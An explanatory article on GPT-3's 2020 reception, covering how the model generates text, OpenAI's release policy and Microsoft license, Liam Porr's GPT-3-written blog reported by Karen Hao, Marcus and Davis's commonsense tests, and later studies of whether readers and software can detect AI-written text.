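# Karen Hao and MIT Technology Review on GPT-3 in 2020: the AI-written blog, the hype and Microsoft's exclusive license

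## What GPT-3 was and what MIT Technology Review published about it

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, first described it in May 2020. It was by far the largest model of its kind, and people who got access soon showed it producing essays, short stories, guitar tabs and web-page code. MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published four articles about it between July and September of that year. The first covered the excitement over the model, and the second covered a student who had filled a blog with its writing. The third was a critical essay on its grasp of the world, and the fourth was a story on Microsoft's exclusive license to the technology. Karen Hao, who reported on AI for the magazine, wrote the article on the blog. Other people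 wrote the two pieces that criticized the hype.

### How the model produces text

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the same principle as its predecessor, GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI post that introduced GPT-2, describes the task as simply predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. GPT-2's training text came from 8 million web pages, which OpenAI gathered by following links that Reddit users had posted and others had upvoted. During training, the program guesses the next word, compares its guess with the actual word, and slightly adjusts its parameters to make the actual word more likely. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that determine its output. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

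GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, up from GPT-2's 1.5 billion. In *GPT-3*, a column on the language-technology industry, Dale (2020) put the model's training text at 499 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and cited an estimate that the computing for a single training run cost $4.6 million. The extra size made the output much more coherent, but GPT-3, like GPT-2, was trained to predict a likely next word, whether or not the resulting sentence is true.

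The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the completion. Each prediction depends on all the words so far, so even a short prompt can shape the completion. Will Douglas Heaven gave an example in the magazine's first article on the model, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*. The artist Mario Klingemann typed in the title "The importance of being on Twitter", the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It". GPT-3 continued with a passable imitation of Jerome that included a holiday at the seaside.

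A prompt can also contain worked examples. *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) illustrates this with translation from English into French. The user writes a few English phrases with their French equivalents, then adds one more English phrase for the model to translate. The examples are part of the text the model continues and don't change its parameters. The survey also covers fine-tuning, in which a developer does change the parameters by training the model further, typically on a few hundred texts at most.

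The same prompt can yield many different completions because each token is drawn at random, using probabilities the model computes. Suppose the prompt is "On Monday morning I felt". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which in this invented example gives 50 percent for "tired", 30 percent for "great" and 20 percent for "nothing". A separate step then draws one of these at random, in those proportions, and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text. If the first draw is "tired", the next sentences will probably be about sleep, while "great" may lead to sentences about a new exercise plan.

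Runs diverge quickly. The probability that two runs start with the same word is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 percent. If every later word had the same chance of matching, two runs would match for ten words in a row about once in 16,000 attempts. Users can turn the randomness down until the program always picks the most likely token, but long passages then tend to become repetitive.

Anyone who shares a completion may have chosen it from several. OpenAI acknowledged this about GPT-2, writing that "it takes a few tries to get a good sample" and that it had picked its published samples by hand. The model could do badly on technical subjects, but about half its samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. At that rate, someone who generates five completions has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one reasonable one. A single good text therefore proves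 that the model can write one, but it is very little evidence of how often the model does so unless we also know how many texts were discarded.

GPT-3 produced good text more often than GPT-2, but users still had to select from its output. Dale relayed an estimate by Gwern Branwen, a writer who had experimented with both models at length. To find one piece of fiction worth showing, Branwen had needed about 100 samples from GPT-2 and about five from GPT-3, given a carefully refined prompt. This is one user's impression, but Dale also thought that many of the impressive demonstrations of 2020 came from people who ran a prompt a few times and kept the best result. The Guardian went further with an op-ed that it presented as a robot's work. Its editors had generated eight essays and spliced together the best parts of each, as they disclosed in a note underneath.

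### The dispute over GPT-2 and the closed beta of GPT-3

Few people could check such demonstrations in the summer of 2020, because OpenAI decided who could use the model. OpenAI began restricting access with GPT-2. On February 14, 2019, it announced that it would release only a much smaller version of that model, for fear that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers had the means to reproduce the model anyway.

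AI researchers were used to sharing their trained models, and many objected when OpenAI held back GPT-2. A day later, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, described the response in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He wrote that general readers were amazed and worried, while academic specialists in language processing were largely negative. The specialists complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to hold it back except to attract media attention.

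OpenAI then moved to what it called staged release. It had released a version 8 percent of full size in February, and it followed with one about a quarter of full size in May and one half the size in August. By then the argument had become more specific, as the interviews in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) show. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built an open copy of GPT-2, argued that secrecy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed imitators, since such models were the best available tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the work was too easy to replicate for the delay to have achieved much, but saw some value in the precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, also defended the delay as a precedent. He argued that if AI researchers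 would one day have to handle really dangerous systems, they needed past cases to learn from, and someone had to create them.

There was some evidence for this worry. Collaborators at Cornell University had found that readers took GPT-2's articles for genuine news nearly as often as they did articles from the New York Times. But OpenAI released the full model on November 5, 2019 (Synced, 2019), and wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

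That finding does not settle who was right. For most of the nine months, the full model was available only to OpenAI, its research partners and the few people able to rebuild it, so an absence of misuse would be about equally likely whether the model was harmless or the precaution worked. Some observers suspected that OpenAI was holding GPT-2 back so that it could license it later. OpenAI gave the whole model away in November, which counts against a commercial motive, at least for GPT-2.

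OpenAI was explicit about its commercial motive for GPT-3. It published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and on June 11 launched an API, which lets outsiders send text to a model on OpenAI's servers and get text back. Outsiders never get the model's weights, so OpenAI can cut off their access at any time, which it could not do to anyone who had downloaded GPT-2. The API began as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), and OpenAI intended to sell access afterwards.

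In its announcement OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API and keeping the models closed:

- Revenue would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that, if it published them, hardly anyone except bigger companies could benefit.
- It could respond to misuse by withdrawing access, which is impossible once a model is public.

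The third reason, now listed last, is the old safety argument about GPT-2, which is still a decent one. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 agreed that a controlled API made the model's use easier to constrain. They also asked who should get access and why, and how a large community of outsiders could probe the model for dangers. The safety and business reasons both support the same policy, so we can't tell from the policy alone which mattered more.

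OpenAI's review of applications also couldn't catch people who used GPT-3 without building one. The company reviewed each application before a customer could put it into service, asking how open-ended and risky it was and who would use it. It promised to shut out spam, harassment and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns). But someone with a login could type a prompt, copy the completion and paste it anywhere, which is all the student in Hao's article did.

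A few companies, including Reddit and the study-aid firm Quizlet, were already in the beta when OpenAI announced it in June. In July OpenAI began admitting selected applicants, and their demonstrations spread on social media. Prices leaked later in the year. Dale listed a free tier of 100,000 tokens, then $100 a month for 2 million and $400 a month for 10 million. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API by September 22, when it announced the license to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020).

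### Hao and the magazine's four articles

Karen Hao trained as a mechanical engineer at MIT and worked at a technology startup before she became a journalist. She worked at MIT Technology Review from 2018 to 2022 and also wrote its AI newsletter, The Algorithm. In February 2020, before GPT-3 appeared, she published a long investigation of OpenAI after spending three days in its office. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reported her main finding, a mismatch between the values the company professed in public and the way it operated in private. *OpenAI Under Fire* summarizes her account that the search for funding had pulled OpenAI away from its founding principles, and that it had grown more secretive while still courting publicity.

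The magazine's GPT-3 articles of 2020 came from several hands:

- On July 20 Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at the magazine, published the piece that contains Klingemann's Jerome pastiche. Its full headline called GPT-3 "shockingly good—and completely mindless", and Heaven stuck to both halves of that.
- On August 14 came Hao (2020), in *A college kid’s fake, AI-generated blog fooled tens of thousands*, on Liam Porr, the student whose GPT-3 post reached the top of Hacker News, a technology forum where users' votes rank the links.
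- On August 22 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both established critics of claims for this kind of AI, published an essay arguing that GPT-3 does not understand what it writes.
- On September 23, a day after Microsoft announced its license, the magazine ran *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), which presented the deal as a departure from OpenAI's mission.

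It is uncertain who wrote the September article. Citations commonly credit Hao, but copies taken from the magazine's feed name Niall Firth, an editor there. The article mentions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had begun telling staff that the company needed to commercialize its technology. Hao had reported on that sort of thing in February, but a colleague could have drawn on her work as easily as she could, so the contents don't show who wrote the article. It is safest to call it the magazine's license story.

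## A student's AI-written blog at the top of Hacker News

In July 2020 Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, started a blog under the name Adolos and used GPT-3 to write most of it. One post reached first place on Hacker News. Porr believed the model would matter more for writing than for programming, and thought nobody would accept this without proof. Hao's article of August 14 brought the episode to a wide audience, and other outlets then covered it.

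### How Porr made the posts

Porr had applied to join the private beta but did not have access. He found a PhD student who did, and who agreed to run prompts for him without handing over the login. Hao describes a script that gave GPT-3 a headline and an introduction and returned several complete versions of the post. Porr chose one and pasted it into Substack, a service for publishing blogs and newsletters. His own account describes a clumsier process, in which he sent prompts to the student over a messaging service and adjusted the model's settings by hand. Porr told Hao that it took "maybe a couple of hours" to get from the idea to a viral post.

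He picked productivity and self-help because he thought GPT-3 wrote beautiful, emotional language but was bad at logic. Readers can check a factual article, and one absurd claim may reveal that a machine wrote it. Self-help is mostly encouragement and personal anecdote, so a gap in the reasoning looks like loose writing.

Porr modeled the headlines on posts that were doing well on Hacker News and on Medium, a blogging site. The archive of Porr's blog, now called *Nothing but Words* (2020), includes "The reading habits of successful people" and "The link between exercise and productivity". The hit was "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking."

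The hit post begins "In order to get something done, maybe we need to think less". Digital Souls' *Was this post written by a machine?* quotes this opening as an example of what GPT-3 can do, but Porr said that he wrote the introductions himself. A passage in The Verge's *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts* is a better sample of the model's work. It defines over-thinking, or "OT", as trying to come up with ideas that someone else has already thought through, and describes the results as usually "impractical, impossible, or even stupid". The Verge's reporter hoped they would have recognized this as a machine's work, but conceded that plenty of human writing online is no better.

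Accounts differ on how much Porr edited. In a copy of her article from the day it came out, Hao describes every post as a direct copy-and-paste, while The Verge reports "very little editing". Porr's own explanation supports The Verge. He said he left the text as unedited as he could, but fixed some simple grammar and a few errors that would have been "dead giveaways", such as a Bob Dylan quotation that GPT-3 had attributed to Emerson. These small changes matter in a test of whether readers can recognize a machine's writing, because Porr removed clues that readers could have used.

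Porr ended the project on August 3 with a post he wrote himself, "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics". He explained what he had done in a longer post on his personal blog. Input's *AI is finally coming for my job* adds that Porr formed the name Adolos by putting an A in front of Dolos, the Greek god of deception. In September he reopened the blog under his own name and promised that he, not GPT-3, had written the announcement.

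### Did the blog fool tens of thousands of people?

Porr reported more than 26,000 visitors and about 60 subscribers. In *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (TechTalks, 2020), Ben Dickson gave the Hacker News totals as 198 points and 71 comments. Anyone can check the Hacker News figures, but Porr is the only source for the visitor count. Dickson wrote that the blog gathered its audience in one week, while Porr said it took two. Two weeks is more likely, since Dickson also dated the popular post to mid-July and Porr was still posting in early August.

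Hao's article circulates under two headlines. The stronger one says the blog fooled tens of thousands of people. The milder one, found on other copies, says roughly that a college kid created a fake, AI-generated blog and it reached number one on Hacker News. The milder headline is accurate. The stronger one is true only if the blog fooled at least 20,000 people, or 77 percent of the visitors Porr counted. Each of them would have had to read enough to form a false belief about the author.

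Nobody measured what the visitors believed. The 60 subscribers were about 0.2 percent of them. Even if every point, comment and subscription came from a different person, they would account for 329 people, or 1.3 percent of visitors. The rest left no sign of what they thought. Some may have read to the end and admired the author, but Dickson suspected that many closed the page after two sentences.

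The votes and comments are ambiguous too, because Hacker News users can vote on a link or discuss it without opening it. One commenter on Porr's post gave advice about overthinking after admitting they had not read the article yet.

Porr first announced, in capitals, that only one person had noticed that GPT-3 was the author, but further down the same post he admitted that this was untrue. One person had written to ask him whether GPT-3 was the author, and several commenters on Hacker News had also guessed it. Hao counted three or four. The thread contains four such comments, about 6 percent of the total. One described the AI-written post as "either something written by GPT-3, or the human equivalent", and another user replied that the remark was below the belt and unacceptable in such a community. Porr said that users downvoted the people who guessed right.

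That reaction makes readers' silence hard to interpret. Calling a stranger's essay machine-written is insulting if the guess is wrong, so a reader with a mild suspicion had good reason to keep quiet. Many readers of a self-help post in 2020 would also never have heard of GPT-3. They would have assumed the author was human without thinking about it, so they were fooled only in a rather weak sense.

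The same thread has the best evidence in Porr's favor. One commenter speculated that people who write such posts must be generally productive people who have run into a small problem. Another restated GPT-3's odd definition of overthinking as advice and explained two problems with it. Both clearly thought a person had written the post, and at least the second had engaged with the part that GPT-3 wrote. So the blog did fool some people, possibly most of those who read it closely, but we can't tell how many from the 26,000 figure.

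### Dickson's critique

Porr's readers had voted for his blog without knowing that GPT-3 wrote it, and he took the votes as proof that they had enjoyed the writing. He contrasted this with an earlier article by Manuel Araoz, which interested people only once Araoz revealed that GPT-3 had written the text.

Dickson thought the Hacker News users had voted for the topic. Users see a post's title first, and a person wrote this one. Of the 22 comment threads under the post, Dickson found only one that approved of the article's points. Most people described their own trouble with productivity, and some argued about the title. Dickson's explanation of the votes seems mostly right to me, but counting approvals understates how much people engaged with the text, since someone who disputes a definition has also read it.

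The rest of the blog had a small audience. Dickson found that few people had shared the other posts on Twitter, and that many of the accounts sharing the hit in July were bots that track the top links on Hacker News. In the blog's archive, the five GPT-3 posts dated July 26 to August 1 have 16 likes in total, while Porr's confession alone has 17. This suggests that most of the 26,000 visitors came because of one successful link. It doesn't prove that the writing was worse than a person's, since most human bloggers never reach the top of Hacker News either. Porr had no comparable posts with human-written bodies, so he couldn't separate the effect of the text from that of the title.

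Dickson also objected to the word "fake", which several outlets had put in their headlines. He argued that bloggers often use pen names and that Porr was not spreading false news. This objection is weaker, because Porr set out to pass a machine's writing off as a person's, and the posts described personal experiences that never happened.

A more serious complaint was that nobody could repeat the test, because Porr had not disclosed the randomness setting, the length of the responses or how much of each introduction he had written. Dickson wanted someone with access to run the same prompts and compare the quality. Knowing how many versions Porr had rejected would have been just as useful. Rerunning the prompts would not reproduce the famous post, but a few dozen runs would show whether it was typical or lucky.

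Dickson suspected Porr had written more of the text than he admitted. One post, about getting past plateaus, has a paragraph that begins "Since I've started this blog I've overcome one plateau after another." GPT-3 had no information about where its text would appear or what Adolos had published before, so Dickson thought Porr would have had to be extremely lucky to get this sentence from it.

Dickson was right about the information GPT-3 lacked, but the model could produce the sentence without it. Porr gave it a text that looked like the start of a blog post, and it only had to continue that text. His prompts could even mention writing, as the introduction to the hit does: "I thought it would be good to write an article about it". Bloggers often refer to their own blogs, so "since I've started this blog" is a fairly likely phrase in a continuation, whether or not it is true. The same post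 attributes a story about Marine boot camp to a friend and later has the narrator recall being there in person, so the output evidently included invented autobiography. Porr was also choosing among several versions, and had reason to prefer one that suited a blog. He could still have added the sentence himself, but it is very weak evidence that he did.

### The forecast of mediocre content

Porr told Hao that he expected a flood of mediocre blog posts because they had become so easy to produce. He also expected media companies to save money, and made a rough estimate for BuzzFeed. He guessed that it had 400 writers earning $42,000 each, and that GPT-3 could make half of them 50 percent more efficient. Then 133 people could do the work of 200, saving about $3 million a year. Porr thought BuzzFeed's staff would resist, leaving room for new "fast and lean" companies with small teams skilled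 at using the model. Dickson agreed that software could take over much low-grade writing, but relayed a reader's objection that publishing more articles would not necessarily bring in more revenue.

The flood of AI-written text did come, though not from GPT-3 in its original form. Visokay, Pan and colleagues analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), and corrected for errors in their AI-detection software. The share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text grew by only 0.2 percentage points a year from 2019 to February 2023, a period that includes GPT-3's first two and a half years. Growth sped up after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It averaged 4.6 points a year until January 2025 and 8.1 points a year after that, and the share reached about 24 percent in August 2026.

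That figure covers old and new pages together. For new pages alone, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 35 percent of websites published by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The marketing agency Graphite looked only at articles and listicles, which are closer to what Porr was producing. It found that AI had written most of the text in about half of the new ones, a share that had barely changed since early 2025 (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026).

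These estimates depend heavily on method. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) also sampled Common Crawl for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, but found signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. Unlike Visokay and colleagues, they did not adjust the total for detection errors, and the two teams selected pages differently. Among pages known to have been published after ChatGPT's release, however, they found AI text on more than a third, close to the estimate by Dolezal and colleagues.

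It is harder to say whether the new text is mediocre. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and about twice as positive in tone. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy as AI text spread, but they had only 33 monthly samples and could have missed a modest one. Much of the text is also on pages that few people will come across. Visokay and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the growth to the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, such as those of small businesses and local organizations.

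Something like Porr's lean media company now exists. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) reported that one person was producing most of the business news site's output, at more than 50 stories a day.

AI-written work has also got past professional editors. In *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*, Nuñez (2026) describes how Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto magazine The Local, received a suspicious pitch. He investigated the freelancer who sent it and found that they had been publishing fake stories in major newsrooms. This is stronger evidence of deception than Porr's visitor count, because those newsrooms had accepted the stories as genuine.

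## Tests of GPT-3 and the argument over hype

Porr's blog was one of many GPT-3 demonstrations in July 2020, though most of the others openly credited the model. The excitement led to an argument about whether fluent text showed any understanding, and to several attempts to test the model properly.

### The July demonstrations and Heaven's objection

Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco, posted short stories, songs, press releases and technical manuals that he had generated with GPT-3, and tweeted that using it "feels like seeing the future". The web developer Sharif Shameem adapted the model to write HTML, the code behind web pages. He typed descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon" and got page layouts back. John Carmack, a well-known games programmer, said the discovery that GPT-3 could more or less write code gave him a slight shiver.

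Sam Altman wrote, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much," adding that the model had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. But he also wrote that AI was going to change the world and that GPT-3 was a very early glimpse of that change.

Heaven went further in his July 20 article, arguing that GPT-3's human-like output and versatility came from excellent engineering, not intelligence. He offered little evidence for this. He said the model made ridiculous errors that revealed a total lack of common sense, but quoted none. He found even its successes shallow, more like cut-and-paste jobs than original compositions, and compared the model to a vast scrapbook of snippets from the internet. But he acknowledged that it wasn't clear exactly what went on inside it.

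The scrapbook comparison fits badly with one of his own examples, Klingemann's pastiche about Twitter in the style of the Victorian humorist Jerome K. Jerome. Jerome died in 1927, so GPT-3 had no passage of his about Twitter to copy. Applying his style to a new subject takes more than gluing snippets together, though it doesn't prove understanding.

Heaven was more persuasive when he wrote that people easily convince themselves that something that looks smart is smart. If so, the excitement was poor evidence of how smart GPT-3 was, and somebody had to test it on questions it couldn't answer with fluency alone.

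### Marcus and Davis's test

Marcus and Davis reported such a test in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, the essay the magazine published on August 22. They had asked OpenAI for research access several times, but OpenAI put them off indefinitely while letting journalists use the model. Marcus and Davis called this a serious breach of scientific ethics. A colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them.

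Each prompt described an everyday situation and stopped where a sensible continuation required some knowledge of the world. They tested biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning, and the ability to keep track of people and objects. In one, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. It looks okay, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

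In another test, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 suggested removing the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. Marcus and Davis pointed out that you would normally tip the table on its side or take off its legs. A table saw is also fixed to a workbench, so it can't cut a door that is still standing.

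They published the full results, from 157 runs of about 80 distinct prompts, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Summers-Stay ran nearly all of the prompts twice, once with no randomness and once with some. Marcus and Davis graded 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

They also called these totals "essentially meaningless", and they were right. They had written the prompts to be difficult. They then tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every one that got a reasonable answer, without keeping count. If GPT-3 would have handled the dropped prompts well, its success rate on everything they wrote would be about 56 percent with 20 dropped prompts and about 95 percent with 720.

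The full list also shows that GPT-3 gave better answers to some of the essay's prompts in other runs. In the other run of the table prompt, GPT-3 wrote that you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. The essay printed only the run with the sawn door. It also printed a run in which someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette and the text then turns to the Cremation Association of North America. The other run continues sensibly, with the cigarette butt getting stuck in the glass. An article in The Conversation later cited the sawn door as a solution that no system with any sense of the world would generate, although GPT-3 had also generated a good one.

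The grape juice failure holds up better, since GPT-3 got it wrong at both settings. The list also has versions of the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. With no randomness, the drinker ended up in the hospital in those three versions and died only in the grape juice one. This supports Marcus and Davis's explanation that GPT-3 was following the story's wording, which usually leads to an unpleasant ending, without working out what the ingredient would do.

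### What a failed prompt can show

Gwern Branwen, whose experiments with GPT-3 were among the most extensive of that summer, thought that tests like this often measured the tester's skill. The model has only the prompt to work from. Human authors seldom mention a blocked nose for no reason, so the grape juice prompt looks like the start of a poisoning story, and a death is a reasonable way to continue one. Branwen argued that a good completion can prove that a model knows something, but a bad one can't prove that it doesn't, so the test should be whether any prompt works. Another user got correct answers to simple commonsense questions by presenting them as a conversation with Stephen Hawking.

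Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. They showed that GPT-3 would call the grape juice drink safe if the prompt first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and offered the two answers as options. But they objected that a user has "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work.

Branwen's argument refutes the strongest conclusion people drew from the failures. The table prompt failed in one run and passed in another with the same wording, so a single failure doesn't show that an ability is missing. But counting a success whenever any prompt works is too lenient when the answer is short. A program that picks between "dangerous" and "safe" at random has an 87.5 percent chance of being right at least once in three rewordings. The person doing the rewording also knows the answer already and can stop when it appears. A fairer test would choose the wording first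 and then use it on new questions.

The argument also doesn't show that GPT-3 is reliable. Someone who needs to know whether a drink is safe can't keep rewording the question until GPT-3 gives the correct answer.

Like GPT-2's hand-picked samples, one convincing pastiche of Jerome shows that the model can produce such writing, but not how often it does. Sabeti, who also wrote the essay *The Generative Age*, acknowledged on his blog that he had made selections for his GPT-3 posts. The July demonstrations were good evidence of GPT-3's abilities, but many people took them as evidence of its typical performance.

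The choice of prompts became an issue again in 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander argued that AI was on a clear path to human level. He gave the then-current version of GPT-3 six prompts that it had failed in 2020. It got four right and one wrong, and one answer was questionable. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. They reran the full set of 80 prompts at one setting and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers.

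The success rate rose from 45 to 50 percent, a difference so small that it could easily be chance. GPT-3 now turned the table sideways. It predicted that the juice wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine, which they graded as flawed. It also gave the wrong answer to a sum about frogs on a log that it had answered correctly in 2020.

However, the count probably understates the improvement. Davis and Marcus noted that the new version was much less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject, and they graded strictly. They failed one answer about a bowl of soup without a spoon only because it suggested asking for a fork. Davis described a later batch, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He had left out about ten correct answers to one story.

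### Controlled tests of readers

Readers' ability to recognize the model's writing is easier to measure, and OpenAI had tested it before anyone outside the company could use GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com. For each one, GPT-3 wrote an article of about 200 words to compare with the original. Software selected and formatted the outputs so that nobody could pick the best ones.

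About 80 people in the United States read a mixture of human-written and GPT-3 articles and rated each on a scale from very likely human to very likely machine. Excluding "I don't know" answers, they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A separate group scored 86 percent on articles from a deliberately bad model, so participants could spot a machine when the writing was poor enough. In a second test, with articles of about 500 words, participants again scored 52 percent on GPT-3.

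If readers recognized some of the articles and guessed at random on the rest, an accuracy of 86 percent would mean that they recognized 72 percent of the articles, and an accuracy of 52 percent would mean that they recognized 4 percent.

OpenAI was testing its own product, but an independent study, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), got much the same result. The researchers recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read five passages of one kind (stories, local news or recipes) and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. Some participants saw human texts mixed with GPT-2's writing, and others saw them mixed with GPT-3's. Participants were right 57.9 percent of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9 percent with GPT-3.

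Participants earned $1.25 for the task, so some may have rushed. But carelessness can't fully explain their results, because similar people on the same pay did better than chance when judging GPT-2's texts. Those judging GPT-3's texts guessed "human" about two-thirds of the time, though humans had written only half the texts, and were certain of about half their answers.

The participants' reasons show why they did so badly. They commented on spelling, grammar and style far more than on meaning, and different people cited the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions. One wrote that "Usually AI has terrible grammer". Another, reading a story by GPT-3, thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son. Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new participants. The most effective kind, three practice rounds with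 the answers explained, raised accuracy only to 55 percent.

Porr's viral post couldn't produce figures like these. The researchers asked every participant for a judgment, so they didn't count silent readers as fooled. They included human texts, so they could tell whether readers were distinguishing between the two or just calling everything human. They also knew what score guessing would produce. Porr's readers had a harder task in some ways, since nobody had warned them that a machine might have written the text, and Porr had selected and edited it. The studies make it likely that most people who actually read his post didn't recognize GPT-3's writing.

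They also don't show that GPT-3 understood anything. In OpenAI's test, the most convincing GPT-3 article was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12 percent of judgments about whether a person or a machine wrote it were correct. The model had a headline and a subtitle but no access to the facts, so it made up the details. Marcus and Davis criticized this combination of fluent prose and unreliable content.

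### Telling current models from people

Later models do even better at passing for human in short encounters. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a human-like persona. They chose GPT-4o, which had no such persona, only 21 percent of the time, so instructions mattered a great deal here too. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes research in which readers struggled to tell AI stories from human ones and often preferred the AI ones, at least until they learned who had written them.

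Experience makes a large difference, however. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or otherwise altered to disguise them. Regular use of the models evidently teaches people what to look for, whereas three practice rounds had barely helped the readers of 2021.

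Software can now do this too. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the best general-purpose models identify AI writing about as well as Pangram, a specialized detector. Pangram caught 97 percent of AI texts and wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of human texts in English. The models could also often name the company behind an AI text, though they had more trouble with open-weight models, which anyone can download. So AI text has remained recognizable, but mostly to readers with practice or the right tools, both of which Porr's audience lacked in 2020.

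### The critics' three claims today

The critics were right that GPT-3 made elementary mistakes and that nobody should rely on it, and Altman had more or less conceded this in July. But Marcus and Davis overstated the point when they wrote that GPT-3 had no sense whatsoever of how words relate to the world. Their own list includes sensible answers, in which a cookie crumbles in lemonade and a diner without a spoon fails to drink soup with a fork. GPT-3 got such things right often enough to be interesting, even though it was too unreliable to trust.

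Marcus and Davis also predicted that more data would produce a more fluent approximation to language but not "trustworthy intelligence", and Heaven's article ran under a subheading predicting that GPT-3 wouldn't bring us closer to true intelligence. The best recent evidence on simple errors comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in groups of four close variants.

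The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86 percent. Much of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that gets each of four independent questions right 97 percent of the time will get all four right only 89 percent of the time.

Like Marcus and Davis, Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models were likely to get wrong. They built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the models' error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower. The benchmark's percentages still mean more than Marcus and Davis's totals, because it covers a planned list of basic skills and all 18 models answered the same questions, whereas Marcus and Davis called their own collection unsystematic.

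The kind of mistake has changed as well. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses there. GPT-3 couldn't process images, so the errors that Marcus and Davis collected were all in text, where today's best models are far more dependable.

Heaven's forecast has failed in any practical sense, since GPT-3's successors now contribute to computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Marcus and Davis's point about the word "trustworthy" holds up better, because 86 percent is too low for work in which every answer matters. Their claim that more text alone wouldn't be enough is harder to judge. Developers also began training models on human ratings and getting them to reason at length before answering, so nobody can credit the improvement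 to data alone.

Philosophers quickly took up the claim about understanding. Zimmermann quoted Heaven's headline in her introduction to *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection of nine philosophers' essays on the model. Marcus and Davis had supported the claim by arguing that GPT-3's mistakes showed it had no idea what it was writing about. They also argued that a system trained only on text learns correlations between words "and nothing more", so it can't understand the world however well it performs.

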